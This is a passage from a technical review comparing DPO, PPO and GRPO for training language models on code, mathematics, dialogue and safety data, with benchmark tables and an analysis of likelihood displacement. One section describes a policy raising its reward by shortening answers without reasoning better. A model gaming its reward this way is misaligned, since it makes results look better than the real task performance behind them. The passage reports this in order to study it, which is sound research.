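The researchers searched a narrower range of hyperparameters for DPO than for PPO. They fixed DPO's learning rate at one millionth, tried several batch sizes and reported the best result. On code, they trained DPO for only one epoch because its performance had deteriorated by the end of it. They trained PPO for 16 epochs and kept the checkpoint that scored best on validation problems.

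A badly chosen coefficient $\beta$ does not explain the gap between DPO and PPO. On APPS with the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO averaged between 12.0% and 12.6% across three values of $\beta$, and PPO between 14.1% and 15.1%. Even with no KL penalty, PPO reached 13.0%.

The learning rate might explain some of PPO's 22-point lead over DPO on CodeContests. With a small enough learning rate, DPO would have left the fine-tuned model almost unchanged, at about 15%, so the 0% result comes from a failed training run and is not the best that offline DPO could do. Compared with 15%, PPO's lead would be about 7 points. That is still substantial, and nothing in the experiments indicates that a better-tuned DPO would have improved on the fine-tuned model.

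### General preference data with Tülu 2

Ivison and colleagues ran a comparison much closer to ordinary RLHF. They started from Tülu 2, an open chat model with 13 billion parameters, and used five existing preference datasets. For each dataset, they trained one model with DPO. They also trained a reward model on the same pairs and used it to train another model with PPO, with prompts from the same dataset. To save computation, they cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs.

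Their reasoning score averages GSM8K with Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult text problems. Their coding score averages two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, with ten attempts at each task. The fine-tuned model scored 47.8 on reasoning and 45.1 on coding before any preference training.

| Preference data | Reasoning: DPO | Reasoning: PPO | PPO's lead | Coding: DPO | Coding: PPO | PPO's lead |
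|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 47.8 | 47.8 | 0.0 | 42.4 | 46.4 | 4.0 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 50.2 | 49.2 | −1.0 | 45.9 | 46.4 | 0.5 |
| HH-RLHF | 47.6 | 48.6 | 1.0 | 44.2 | 45.9 | 1.7 |
| Nectar | 45.8 | 51.2 | 5.4 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 50.9 | 52.0 | 1.1 | 45.9 | 47.7 | 1.8 |
| Average | 48.5 | 49.8 | 1.3 | 43.5 | 46.4 | 2.9 |

PPO's average lead of 1.3 points over DPO on reasoning comes mostly from Nectar, a synthetic dataset. Across the other four datasets, the average lead is 0.3 points. On one of these, Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from people comparing chatbots, DPO did better at reasoning. PPO's lead on coding is more consistent across datasets. It led on all five, and its average lead without Nectar is still 2.0 points.

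Even the Nectar result depends partly on the number of pairs. In a separate experiment, Ivison and colleagues trained with DPO on all 180,099 Nectar pairs and got 47.8 on reasoning and 43.2 on coding, 2.0 and 4.2 points higher than with a third of the pairs. But DPO scored lower on both with 500,000 StackExchange pairs than with 60,908. Changing the size of a single dataset therefore moved DPO's scores by about as much as the average difference between DPO and PPO.

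The tuning was more even than in the programming study. For DPO, the researchers tried three values of $\beta$ and three learning rates. For PPO, they tried four strengths of KL penalty, several batch sizes and up to three epochs. They ran these searches on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, so the results on those two datasets give the fairest comparison of the two methods when tuned. PPO scored about 1 point higher on reasoning and just under 2 points higher on coding on these datasets.

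PPO also lets a developer improve the reward model separately. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback, PPO raised the policy's GSM8K score from 46% to 53%. A 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data raised it to 58%. When the researchers also switched the training prompts to questions from GSM8K's training set, their best model reached 62%.

Larger reward models did not always help, however. When the reward models were trained on a broader mixture of datasets, including some mathematics, the policy scored 51% on GSM8K with the 13-billion-parameter reward model and 51.5% with the 70-billion-parameter one. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test that uses a fixed set of pairs, was a poor guide to how well a reward model would train a policy. The 13-billion-parameter model had the highest RewardBench score of all four reward models but produced the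 weakest policy on GSM8K.

The researchers also noticed that their PPO models were far more likely than their DPO models to work through a problem step by step without being shown how, and they suggest that this may explain PPO's better reasoning scores. But their GSM8K and Big-Bench Hard prompts included worked examples, so the DPO models also had step-by-step solutions to imitate. The difference might matter more in ordinary use, where users rarely supply examples.

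In a smaller experiment with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the fine-tuned model scored 58.6 on reasoning. DPO lowered the score to 56.2 and PPO with an 8-billion-parameter reward model lowered it to 57.0, while PPO with the 70-billion-parameter reward model raised it to 60.8. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to that last setup lowered the score to 40.6, a far larger change than any difference between PPO and DPO on the original prompts.

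### Separating the algorithm from the rest of the recipe

These experiments show which complete recipe produced the better model. They cannot show which part of PPO was responsible, because the two methods differed in several ways at once. PPO always had a critic and DPO never did, and the methods also learned from different answers:

| Comparison | What DPO learned from | What PPO learned from |
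|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, APPS | Programs sampled from the model and labelled by tests, plus solutions from the dataset | Test results on new programs throughout training |
| Xu and colleagues, CodeContests, offline DPO | Correct and incorrect programs from the dataset | Test results on new programs throughout training |
| Ivison and colleagues | A fixed set of ranked answers | New answers, scored by a reward model trained on the same rankings |

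The programming experiments used no learned reward model, so a reward model cannot explain the gap between DPO and PPO. A lack of fresh samples may not explain it either, because iterative DPO generated new programs and still solved only 3.2% of the CodeContests problems. This suggests, but does not establish, that the critic or the DPO loss is the cause.

That conclusion would hold only if iterative DPO matched PPO in everything else, and it did not. PPO generated new programs for every batch, while iterative DPO generated them in rounds. On the hardest APPS problems, DPO's chosen program came from the dataset and its rejected program from the model. The policy could lower its loss on such a pair by learning to prefer the style of the dataset's solutions, even without learning what made them correct. Lanchantin and colleagues ran a cleaner test that kept the DPO loss and changed only how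 recently the policy had generated the answers.

In the Tülu 2 comparison, both methods used the same labels, but PPO used far more computation. DPO training on UltraFeedback took about nine hours, while PPO took three days after ten hours of reward model training. Ivison and colleagues did not measure how much DPO would have improved if they had spent the extra computation on generating and ranking more answers.

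PPO can also score higher than DPO because DPO has made the model worse. In the Tülu 2 experiments, DPO lowered the average coding score by 1.6 points and PPO raised it by 1.3, so the drop under DPO accounted for more than half of the 2.9-point gap. In *Mars-PO*, Lou, Wang and An (2024) saw a similar decline in mathematics when they applied ordinary DPO to three models that already had extensive mathematical training, using pairs of correct and incorrect solutions that each model had written itself. They did not run PPO for comparison.

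| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after DPO | MATH before | MATH after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 95.6 | 89.6 | 83.4 | 72.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 87.9 | 87.3 | 51.8 | 51.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.6 | 79.1 | 50.4 | 42.5 |

Lou and colleagues suspect overfitting, since all three models had probably been trained on a lot of similar material. The DeepSeek model in the middle row does not fit this explanation well, because it had already been through reinforcement learning on GSM8K and MATH questions and still lost the least.

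The choice of pairs had a larger effect. When the researchers added a term to the DPO loss that directly rewards the probability of the chosen answer, the Llama model scored 43.1% on MATH. They then kept this loss but drew the chosen answers from all three models, using a 72-billion-parameter reward model to select the best, and the Llama model scored 55.5% after one round. Some of that gain surely came from copying the much stronger Qwen model. Still, the 12-point difference under the same loss is larger than most of the reported gaps between DPO and PPO, so a single "DPO" score is hard to interpret without knowing where the pairs came from.

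### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies usually compare DPO with GRPO instead of PPO. Neither DPO nor GRPO uses a critic, so a critic can't explain any performance gap between them.

In the most controlled comparison, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K problems with the same code, optimiser and learning rate for every method. DPO used preference pairs that the models had generated. At 1.5 billion parameters, DPO scored 49.1% on GSM8K and a version of GRPO scored 58.0%. The 8.9-point difference is far larger than the variation between repeated runs, about 0.6 points for each method. Reinforcement learning without a critic can therefore beat offline DPO on mathematics.

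Other results in the study limit how far this one extends. At 0.5 billion parameters, DPO was ahead by 1.5 points. At 1.5 billion, two other versions of GRPO scored 39.6% and 5.2%, both below DPO, so the advantage was specific to one version of GRPO, not general to online training. Li did no online runs at 3 or 7 billion parameters, so DPO's improvement on GSM8K at 7 billion, from 75.8% to 83.9%, can't be compared with GRPO.

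Li also tested the 1.5-billion-parameter models on MATH, where the gap disappeared, with GRPO scoring 26.6% and DPO 26.5%. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training. However, these models had trained only on GSM8K's much easier problems, so the comparison measures how well their gains carry over to harder ones, not which method would do better if both trained on competition mathematics.

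Formatting probably accounts for little of the 8.9-point gap on GSM8K, although Li attributes the gap to the benchmark rewarding correct formatting. At 1.5 billion parameters, scores under strict and lenient rules for how to write the final answer differed by less than 1.4 points. Formatting had a much larger effect on the untrained 3-billion-parameter model, which got 10.7% under strict rules and 62.9% under lenient ones.

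Changing the DPO loss did not close the gap either. Li ran 20 versions of the loss five times each at 1.5 billion parameters. The best reached 53.9%, and none beat the original by a statistically significant margin after Li corrected for the number of comparisons. Each version used its published default settings, so some might have done better with tuning.

In *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, Oh, Choi and colleagues (2025) did tune DPO, and it performed much better than the older studies would suggest. Before training, they sampled eight solutions to each problem in the MATH training set, then used DPO on this fixed collection. DPO raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.8% to 47.9%, while supervised fine-tuning raised it to only 40.8%. On three programming benchmarks, DPO raised the same model's average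 from 32.0% to 40.3%, and its score on LiveCodeBench, the hardest of the three, nearly doubled from 11.5% to 22.2%.

Oh and colleagues searched over the settings of every method they compared, whereas Xu and colleagues and Li each ran DPO at a single learning rate, one millionth. The best rate varies with the model, the batch size and the length of training, so neither study necessarily chose badly, but testing only one rate cannot show how well DPO would have done at a better one. This problem is common. For example, *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared the methods on Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with the same settings throughout, and acknowledges that these may not suit every size.

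The gains from tuned DPO depended on the model. The mathematics average rose by 2.0 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and did not change for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The third model, a general-purpose base model, gained by far the most.

Results from Oh and colleagues allow a rough, indirect comparison of DPO with online reinforcement learning. They developed a different offline method that reached about 73% on Math500 in three hours, including data generation. DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, needed about 17 hours on the same hardware to reach a similar score. DPO scored 69.4%, up from 56.8% before training. By this estimate, tuned offline DPO achieved most of the improvement from online training and finished about four points behind. Since their other offline method scored about as well as DAPO, fixed data alone need not cause a gap of that size. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026) likewise reports competitive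 results on difficult reasoning benchmarks from offline reinforcement learning, though not from DPO.

*Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (2025) compared DPO and GRPO for training an image generator that reasons before producing an image. DPO did better by an average of 11.5% on the benchmark that matched its training, while GRPO generalised better to a different benchmark. Li found nearly the reverse in mathematics, where GRPO had an advantage on the training task but not on others. Image quality and mathematical correctness are very different targets, so the image results are weak evidence about reasoning in text, but they are evidence against a fixed ranking of the two methods.

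The older finding that reinforcement learning does better than offline DPO therefore holds up in part, with support at 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K and, less directly, at 4 billion on Math500. The stronger finding, that DPO cannot improve a model's programming and may badly damage it, does not hold in general, since DPO on a model's own solutions clearly helped Qwen3-4B-Base. The later result combined newer models, self-generated answers and better tuning, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

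The newer comparisons remain small by current standards. As late as November 2026, *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) ran its DPO and GRPO baselines on the same pool of problems with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and repeated the GRPO runs on a 7-billion-parameter model. None of these studies includes PPO with a critic, so PPO's large advantage on Code Llama has not been retested against a well-tuned DPO on a recent model.

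## Experiments that change how recently the training answers were generated

One explanation for DPO's weaker results on reasoning is that its training answers become outdated. Offline DPO learns from answers generated before training began. As the policy changes during training, it starts to make new mistakes, and the dataset may contain no examples of them. PPO and GRPO avoid this problem by generating new answers throughout training. If outdated answers are the cause, training DPO on fresh answers should close the gap with no change to its loss, but if the loss is the cause, fresh answers should make little difference.

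The way to find out is to keep the DPO loss and change only how often the policy generates new answers.

### Fresh and stale answers in mathematics

Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta ran this experiment by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 257,000 problems from NuminaMath, a public collection of mathematics problems with solutions. A copy of the model generated several answers to each problem, and a checking tool marked them right or wrong. The researchers then used DPO to train the model on one correct and one incorrect answer to each problem, picked at random.

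The researchers varied how often they replaced the copy of the model that generated the training answers with the current policy. They never replaced it in offline DPO, replaced it after every 100 or every 10 updates in semi-online DPO, and replaced it after every update in online DPO. They also trained the same model with GRPO, using eight answers per problem and a new copy at every update.

The table gives accuracy as a percentage, with standard errors in brackets. AMC23 is a small set of problems from a 2023 American school competition.

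| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath test set | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 (1.6) | 33.9 (0.6) | 23.7 (5.2) |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 (1.6) | 36.4 (0.6) | 28.8 (7.0) |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 updates | 58.9 (1.2) | 39.3 (0.4) | 35.1 (5.3) |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 (1.1) | 39.4 (0.5) | 31.4 (4.3) |
| Online DPO | 58.7 (1.2) | 39.6 (0.5) | 32.9 (5.2) |
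| GRPO | 58.1 (1.3) | 38.8 (0.5) | 33.6 (5.1) |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 5.0 points on Math500 and 3.2 on the NuminaMath test set. Offline DPO achieved only about half the improvement that the same loss produced with fresh answers. Online DPO and GRPO differed by less than a point on all three tests. The semi-online runs differed from online DPO by up to 1.5 points on Math500 and 2.2 on AMC23, though AMC23 is too noisy to add much evidence. The run that replaced its answer-generating copy of the model only every 100 updates scored slightly above online DPO on Math500 and AMC23 and 0.3 points below it on the NuminaMath test set, so answers up to 100 updates old worked about as well as new ones.

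The standard errors are calculated from 50 generated answers to each test problem, so they measure randomness in testing but not variation between training runs. Small differences in the table, such as the 1.7 points between the two semi-online runs on Math500, are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

In the semi-online and online runs, the researchers also replaced DPO's reference model with the current policy whenever they replaced the copy that generated the training answers. In the offline run, the reference model stayed fixed. Updating the reference lets the policy move further from its starting point, which may explain some of the 5-point gap. The published results do not include an offline run with an updated reference, which would have tested this.

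The same study's experiment on everyday requests avoids this problem because the reference model stayed fixed in every run. A learned reward model ranked the answers, and GPT-4 judged the results on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. Offline DPO won 53.2% of comparisons, semi-online DPO with a refresh every 10 updates won 81.6%, online DPO 83.1% and GRPO 75.2%. Fresh answers can therefore help even when the reference model doesn't change. However, the experiment used only 1,000 prompts, and a full pass through them took about 32 of the planned 1,500 updates. Offline DPO reused the same pairs many times while the other runs kept generating new ones, so some of the benefit may come from having more distinct pairs rather than more recent ones.

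Fresh answers also help only with what the reward measures. After online DPO on everyday requests alone, the model's Math500 score fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on everyday requests and mathematics problems together raised it to 57.3%, close to the result from mathematics alone.

All of these runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which Lanchantin and colleagues name as a limitation. The study shows that DPO can match GRPO, but it does not compare DPO with PPO, because none of the runs used a critic.

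### Length and entropy collapse

Online DPO was hard to keep stable, which the accuracy table does not show. When the researchers kept the reference model fixed during online training on mathematics, the policy's answers became extremely short and its accuracy on validation problems fell. At the start of training, the model's short answers were more likely to be correct than its long ones, so a policy can improve its reward for a while by favouring short answers, without reasoning any better. In stable runs, answers gradually grew longer.

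Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, also fell sharply in every online and semi-online run on mathematics, with both GRPO and DPO. A policy with low entropy writes nearly the same answer each time, so fewer sets of answers contain both right and wrong ones to learn from. The researchers added a term to the loss that rewards entropy, but could not find a setting that kept entropy reliably stable. Entropy did not appear to fall in offline DPO, but they measured it on the training answers, which the offline policy had not written, so they could have missed a fall.

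DPO runs also sometimes diverged suddenly. The remedy was to raise epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimiser that limits the size of updates when gradients are close to zero. The mathematics runs used 0.0001, compared with 0.00000001 for everyday requests. On everyday requests, training was too unstable to use when the answers were refreshed only every 100 updates.

Lanchantin and colleagues added a likelihood term to the loss, as some earlier studies had done. This term is the supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen answer. It brought no benefit, and they note that the probability of chosen answers had not fallen much without it. They also paired every correct answer with every incorrect one instead of picking a single pair. This made no substantial difference, and neither did combining the all-pairs loss with GRPO's.

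### How close the two losses are on fresh answers

The similar results of online DPO and GRPO are less surprising once their updates are written side by side. Suppose the policy writes $K$ answers to a problem, of which $m$ are correct and $n$ are wrong. Let $\bar g_+$ be the average of $\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the correct answers and $\bar g_-$ the average over the wrong ones. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that, without clipping or a KL penalty, GRPO moves the policy in the direction

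$$\frac{\sqrt{mn}}{K}\,\big(\bar g_+ - \bar g_-\big)$$

The difference between the two averages equals the average of $\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)$ over every pair of a correct answer $y_w$ and a wrong answer $y_l$. DPO's gradient contains the same expression for each pair, so the methods differ only in the positive weight each gives to a pair.

GRPO gives all the pairs from one problem the same weight, which depends on how often the policy solves it. With eight answers, the weighting factor $\sqrt{mn}/K$ is 0.50 if four are correct and 0.33 if one is. Lanchantin and colleagues left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which changes the factor to $mn/K^2$, or 0.25 and 0.11 in the same two cases. Their version therefore gave relatively more weight to problems that the policy solved about half the time.

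DPO weights each pair by $\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)$, which shrinks as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly. If the reference model has just been replaced by the current policy, every implicit reward is zero and the weight is $0.5\beta$ for every pair. The published settings for the online runs on mathematics imply that this happened at every update, so the weight never changed and nothing in the loss pulled the policy back towards its starting point. Online DPO in that form was almost the same algorithm as GRPO, apart from how much emphasis each puts on different problems. Training on one random pair estimates the same average as training on all pairs, but with more noise, which may be why the all-pairs loss made so little difference.

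The resemblance is closest when GRPO uses groups of two. If one answer has a higher reward than the other, dividing by the standard deviation always turns their advantages into 1 and −1, so rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 produce the same update as rewards of 0.6 and 0.5. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) finds that, with two answers, GRPO responds only to which reward is higher, and a preference pair contains the same information.

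On hard problems, small groups often give GRPO nothing to learn from, because it learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. The group size it needs therefore depends on difficulty, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, about 10% of groups of two answers will include both a success and a failure, compared with 34% of groups of eight and 56% of groups of sixteen. The same limit applies to DPO when its pairs come from the policy's own answers. In the Meta experiments, GRPO scored 55.7% on Math500 with four answers per problem, 58.1% with eight and 57.6% with twelve.

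This equivalence does not extend to stale answers. On answers from the current policy, GRPO's unscaled update estimates the direction that most increases the expected reward. DPO can compute a gradient from answers from any source, but Lanchantin and colleagues note that no theorem establishes how much a fall in its loss raises the expected reward. With old data, an update may mainly change the probabilities of answers that the current policy would almost never generate.

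### Earlier experiments on summaries, dialogue and safety

In 2024, researchers studied the effect of freshly generated training answers on tasks other than reasoning. The most thorough study, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), came from Google DeepMind. It used T5 models with 770 million parameters and four datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and chatbot conversations. An 11-billion-parameter preference model, instead of human judges, labelled the original pairs of answers and later evaluated the trained policies.

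The offline runs trained directly on these labelled pairs. The online runs used the same pairs to train a smaller preference model, which then ranked new answers from the policy. Both used IPO, a loss related to DPO's that aims for a fixed margin between the chosen and rejected answers instead of an ever larger one. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, online training generally gave better answers, and its best results were higher on all four datasets. The researchers searched over settings for offline training but used one fixed configuration for online training, so poor tuning of the offline runs is unlikely to explain the gap.

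They then saved every pair from an online run as a fixed dataset. Training on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, since the model starts from the same weights and sees the same data. Shuffling the pairs keeps the same answers, but the model no longer trains on each answer at the stage when the policy generated it. On three of the four datasets, training on shuffled pairs worked little better than ordinary offline training. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which agrees with the later result that mathematics answers can be 100 updates old.

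This is strong evidence that a wider range of answers does not by itself close the gap. Higher-quality answers did not close it either. When the fully trained online policy wrote both answers in every pair, offline training on those pairs barely improved the starting model. Pairs were more useful if the starting model had written at least one of the answers. The most important factor in these experiments was how closely the answers matched what the policy was likely to write at that point in training.

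When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with supervised fine-tuning on the better answer in each pair, the shuffled data worked about as well as online data. Stale answers may therefore do more harm under a loss that lowers the probability of some answers than under one that only raises probabilities. The gap between online and offline training narrowed slowly as the policy grew to 3 and then 11 billion parameters, but it did not disappear.

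After offline training, a policy used as a classifier picked the preferred answer in 60 to 70% of the dataset's pairs, while the online policy stayed near or below 50%. The online policy still wrote better answers, so a lower DPO loss on a fixed dataset is weak evidence that a policy has learned to write good answers.

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports that fresh answers matter more when the reward favours answers the starting model rarely writes. In one task, the reward favoured the shortest possible answers, which the starting model rarely wrote. With PPO, the model learned faster and ended up writing shorter answers when it trained on each answer sooner after generating it. In another task, the reward favoured answers of typical length, and the age of the answers made almost no difference.

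In the same study, DPO with newly sampled answers beat offline DPO, PPO and online supervised methods on the short-answer task, but all of them did about equally well on the typical-length task. By analogy, newly sampled answers should matter most for mathematics problems that the starting model seldom solves. However, the study did not test this prediction on mathematics, and reaching a target length requires no chain of reasoning.

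Xu and colleagues also showed the effect of a mismatch between the policy and its data in an experiment on safety. They took a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model already fine-tuned on general instructions and trained it on SafeRLHF, a dataset of answers labelled for helpfulness and safety.

| Training | Safe answers (%) | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6 | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4 | −4.19 |
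| DPO after fine-tuning on safe answers from the dataset | 71.8 | −1.62 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 86.7 | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 99.7 | −3.27 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 99.9 | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5 | 1.69 |

Fine-tuning on the dataset's safe answers brought the model closer to the preference data and raised its safety rate by 16.4 points. Generating new answers for each round raised the rate to PPO's level, but the policy remained much less helpful than PPO's. These iterative runs also took their labels from a learned reward model, so the new answers may not account for all of the improvement. Some of the original pairs contained two unsafe answers or two safe ones, and removing them achieved much of the same improvement without new answers, raising the safety rate of ordinary DPO to 95.8%.

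On the HH-RLHF dialogue data, iterative DPO scored 0.678, which closed more than half of the gap between offline DPO (0.611) and PPO (0.718).

### Iterative DPO against reinforcement learning

Iterative DPO for reasoning usually trains in long rounds, and the policy generates new solutions only between rounds. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) used this method to raise the GSM8K accuracy of Llama-2-70b-chat from 55.6% to 81.6%. This early result showed that DPO could produce large gains in mathematics, but not whether reinforcement learning would have done better.

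The method added a likelihood term to the DPO loss, and accuracy was lower without it. Later studies disagree about whether the term helps:

| Study | Model | Effect of adding the term |
|---|---|---|
| *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* | Llama-2-70b-chat | Better accuracy |
| *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) | Gemma-1.1-it-7B | Worse accuracy |
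| Lanchantin and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No benefit |
| *GroupDPO* (2026) | Olmo 3 7B | Prevented complete failure |

In the *GroupDPO* experiment, a variant of DPO without the term averaged 38.2% on six mathematics tests after 200 updates and 0% by the end of training. With the term and the same $\beta$, it finished at 46.5%. *Building Math Agents* suggests that the term helps when supervised fine-tuning has left the starting model underfitted, and otherwise makes the model's output less varied. A comparison that includes or omits the term by default may therefore be unfair to DPO.

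The same mathematics agent study varied the number of solutions per problem used in each round. The trained model scored 49.2% on MATH with 6 solutions and 51.2% with either 12 or 30. When all 30 solutions came from the current policy instead of the default mix of sources, it scored 49.5%. The most recent data therefore did not give the best result here, although a difference of under 2 points on one model could be noise.

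Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, compared several iterative DPO recipes with Simple-RL, a reinforcement learning recipe, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The DPO recipes included the earlier DPO-VP and DPO-R1, as well as the researchers' own method, LoRR, which trains on each batch several times and periodically moves the policy's weights part of the way back towards their initial values. The researchers considered the amounts of training data similar enough for a fair comparison.

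| Method | Math500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench | AMC23 | AIME24 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 66.2 | 10.7 | 24.1 | 47.5 | 23.3 | 34.4 |
| Simple-RL | 77.8 | 32.7 | 40.7 | 57.5 | 20.0 | 45.7 |
| DPO-R1 | 75.4 | 27.6 | 38.8 | 60.0 | 23.3 | 45.0 |
| DPO-VP | 76.0 | 30.9 | 38.2 | 62.5 | 26.7 | 46.9 |
| LoRR, third round | 75.6 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 60.0 | 30.0 | 47.8 |

Two of the three DPO recipes have higher averages than Simple-RL, but the averages give the 30 problems in AIME24 and the 40 in AMC23 as much weight as the 500 in Math500. DPO-VP's lead comes entirely from solving two more problems on each of the two small tests, and Simple-RL did better on the other three. LoRR beat Simple-RL by 3.3 points on Minerva but trailed it on Math500 and OlympiadBench. These results suggest that iterative DPO performs about as well as reinforcement learning, but they do not show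 that it is better.

The choice of reinforcement learning baseline also affects the conclusion. PURE-VR, another baseline in the same comparison, averaged only 37.6, so the gap between it and Simple-RL was far larger than the gap between Simple-RL and any of the DPO recipes.

Iterative DPO can require little computation. Liu and colleagues trained LoRR for three rounds on 8,000 problems in two days, using a single Nvidia A100 processor. LoRR labelled its answers with a general-purpose reward model and mixed in a supervised loss, so its result does not show how plain DPO performs with fresh answers. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) made iterative DPO itself more efficient. Their method, PACE, equalled or beat DPO-R1 with 16 answers per problem while using about a fifth of the computation. They found that generating more answers gave diminishing returns and made it more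 likely that a flawed solution would pass the check.

New rounds can bring only a small improvement. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Liu and colleagues found that DPO on existing pairs raised the average over six mathematics tests from 25.6 to 26.1, and three rounds with new answers raised it to 27.2. The score on MATH fell from 36.7 to 36.1. A general reward model ranked the answers in this experiment too, which may have made the labels less accurate than labels based on checking the final answer.

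### Conflicting results on APPS and NuminaMath

The success of DPO with fresh answers on mathematics conflicts with the 2024 results on APPS, where iterative DPO left Code Llama worse than supervised fine-tuning at every size. Xu and colleagues compared DPO with PPO, while the Meta group compared it with GRPO, but this difference cannot explain the conflict because iterative DPO on APPS fell below its own starting point.

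The two experiments differed in at least four other ways:

| Difference | APPS, 2024 | NuminaMath, 2025 | Evidence about its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the policy generated answers | In rounds | Every 1, 10 or 100 updates | No clear effect between 1 and 100 updates; longer rounds not compared |
| Chosen answer if every attempt failed | A solution from the dataset | None, because the run skipped the problem | No direct test |
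| Starting model | Code Llama | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DPO on APPS depended heavily on prior fine-tuning |
| Task | Competitive programming | Mathematics | Later DPO runs improved programming |

Researchers have tested sampling frequency better than the other differences, but only over part of the range. At 64 problems per update, one pass through the NuminaMath training problems would take about 4,000 updates. A round of iterative DPO often lasts for a full pass, much longer than the 100-update interval that worked in the Meta experiment. Stale answers must start to do harm somewhere between refreshing every 100 updates and never refreshing, but the experiment does not show where. The gains from DPO-VP and other iterative recipes suggest that training with long rounds can still work.

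The source of the chosen answers may matter more. On the many APPS problems where all of Code Llama's attempts failed, the chosen answer was a solution from the dataset and the rejected answer was one of the model's own programs. Half of each pair on these hardest problems was therefore in effect offline data, even though the method was iterative. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), if the chosen answer is very different from anything the model would write, raising its probability may not teach the model to reason in a similar way.

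Some evidence suggests that outside answers are not the only problem. In the summary and dialogue experiments, Tang and colleagues found that pairs could work well when only one answer came from the starting model. In *LegalDrill*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model write both answers in every pair, one of them deliberately flawed and based on the smaller model's mistakes. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters improved from 79% to 96% accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions about consumer contracts. However, they first fine-tuned the small model on the chosen answers, so part of the gain may come from that step.

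Xu and colleagues' test on APPS shows that the starting model affects DPO for Code Llama, since DPO did far better from a fine-tuned model than from a pretrained one. This does not explain why iterative DPO made the fine-tuned models worse. The Llama model used for NuminaMath had already been through extensive instruction training and could solve nearly half of Math500, so it could often generate both a correct and an incorrect answer itself.

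Oh and colleagues improved Qwen3-4B-Base on three programming benchmarks by training it on a fixed set of its own solutions to mathematics problems, with no fresh answers. This shows that programming itself is not the obstacle, and that stale answers can still allow large gains, at least in a newer model with well-tuned settings.

A direct test would be to train Code Llama on APPS with the DPO loss, using the current model to generate new training programs at least every 100 updates and skipping every problem it never solves correctly. If the model still performed worse than before training, stale answers and solutions written by others could not be the main cause. The most likely remaining causes would be the training settings, the model itself or the way the DPO loss treats correct programs.

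## What the DPO loss does to the probability of correct answers

The DPO loss can fall while correct answers become less likely. The loss depends only on the margin between the implicit rewards of the correct answer and the rejected one, so training can reduce it by lowering the probability of both, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training lowers the log-probability of a correct solution by 2 and that of an incorrect one by 12. The implicit rewards become −0.2 and −1.2, so the margin is 1.0 and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.313, even though the correct solution is now about seven times less likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that training can keep reducing the loss by driving the rejected answer's probability towards zero, regardless of the chosen answer's probability.

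Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect likelihood displacement. They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of a dataset's chosen answers while the loss falls. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which GPT-2 Medium trained on 100 dialogue pairs for 1,000 epochs. The average log-probability of the chosen answers fell from −247 to −308, and that of the rejected answers from −259 to −437.

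When the chosen and rejected answers both lose probability, other answers must gain it, because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the answers that gain are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

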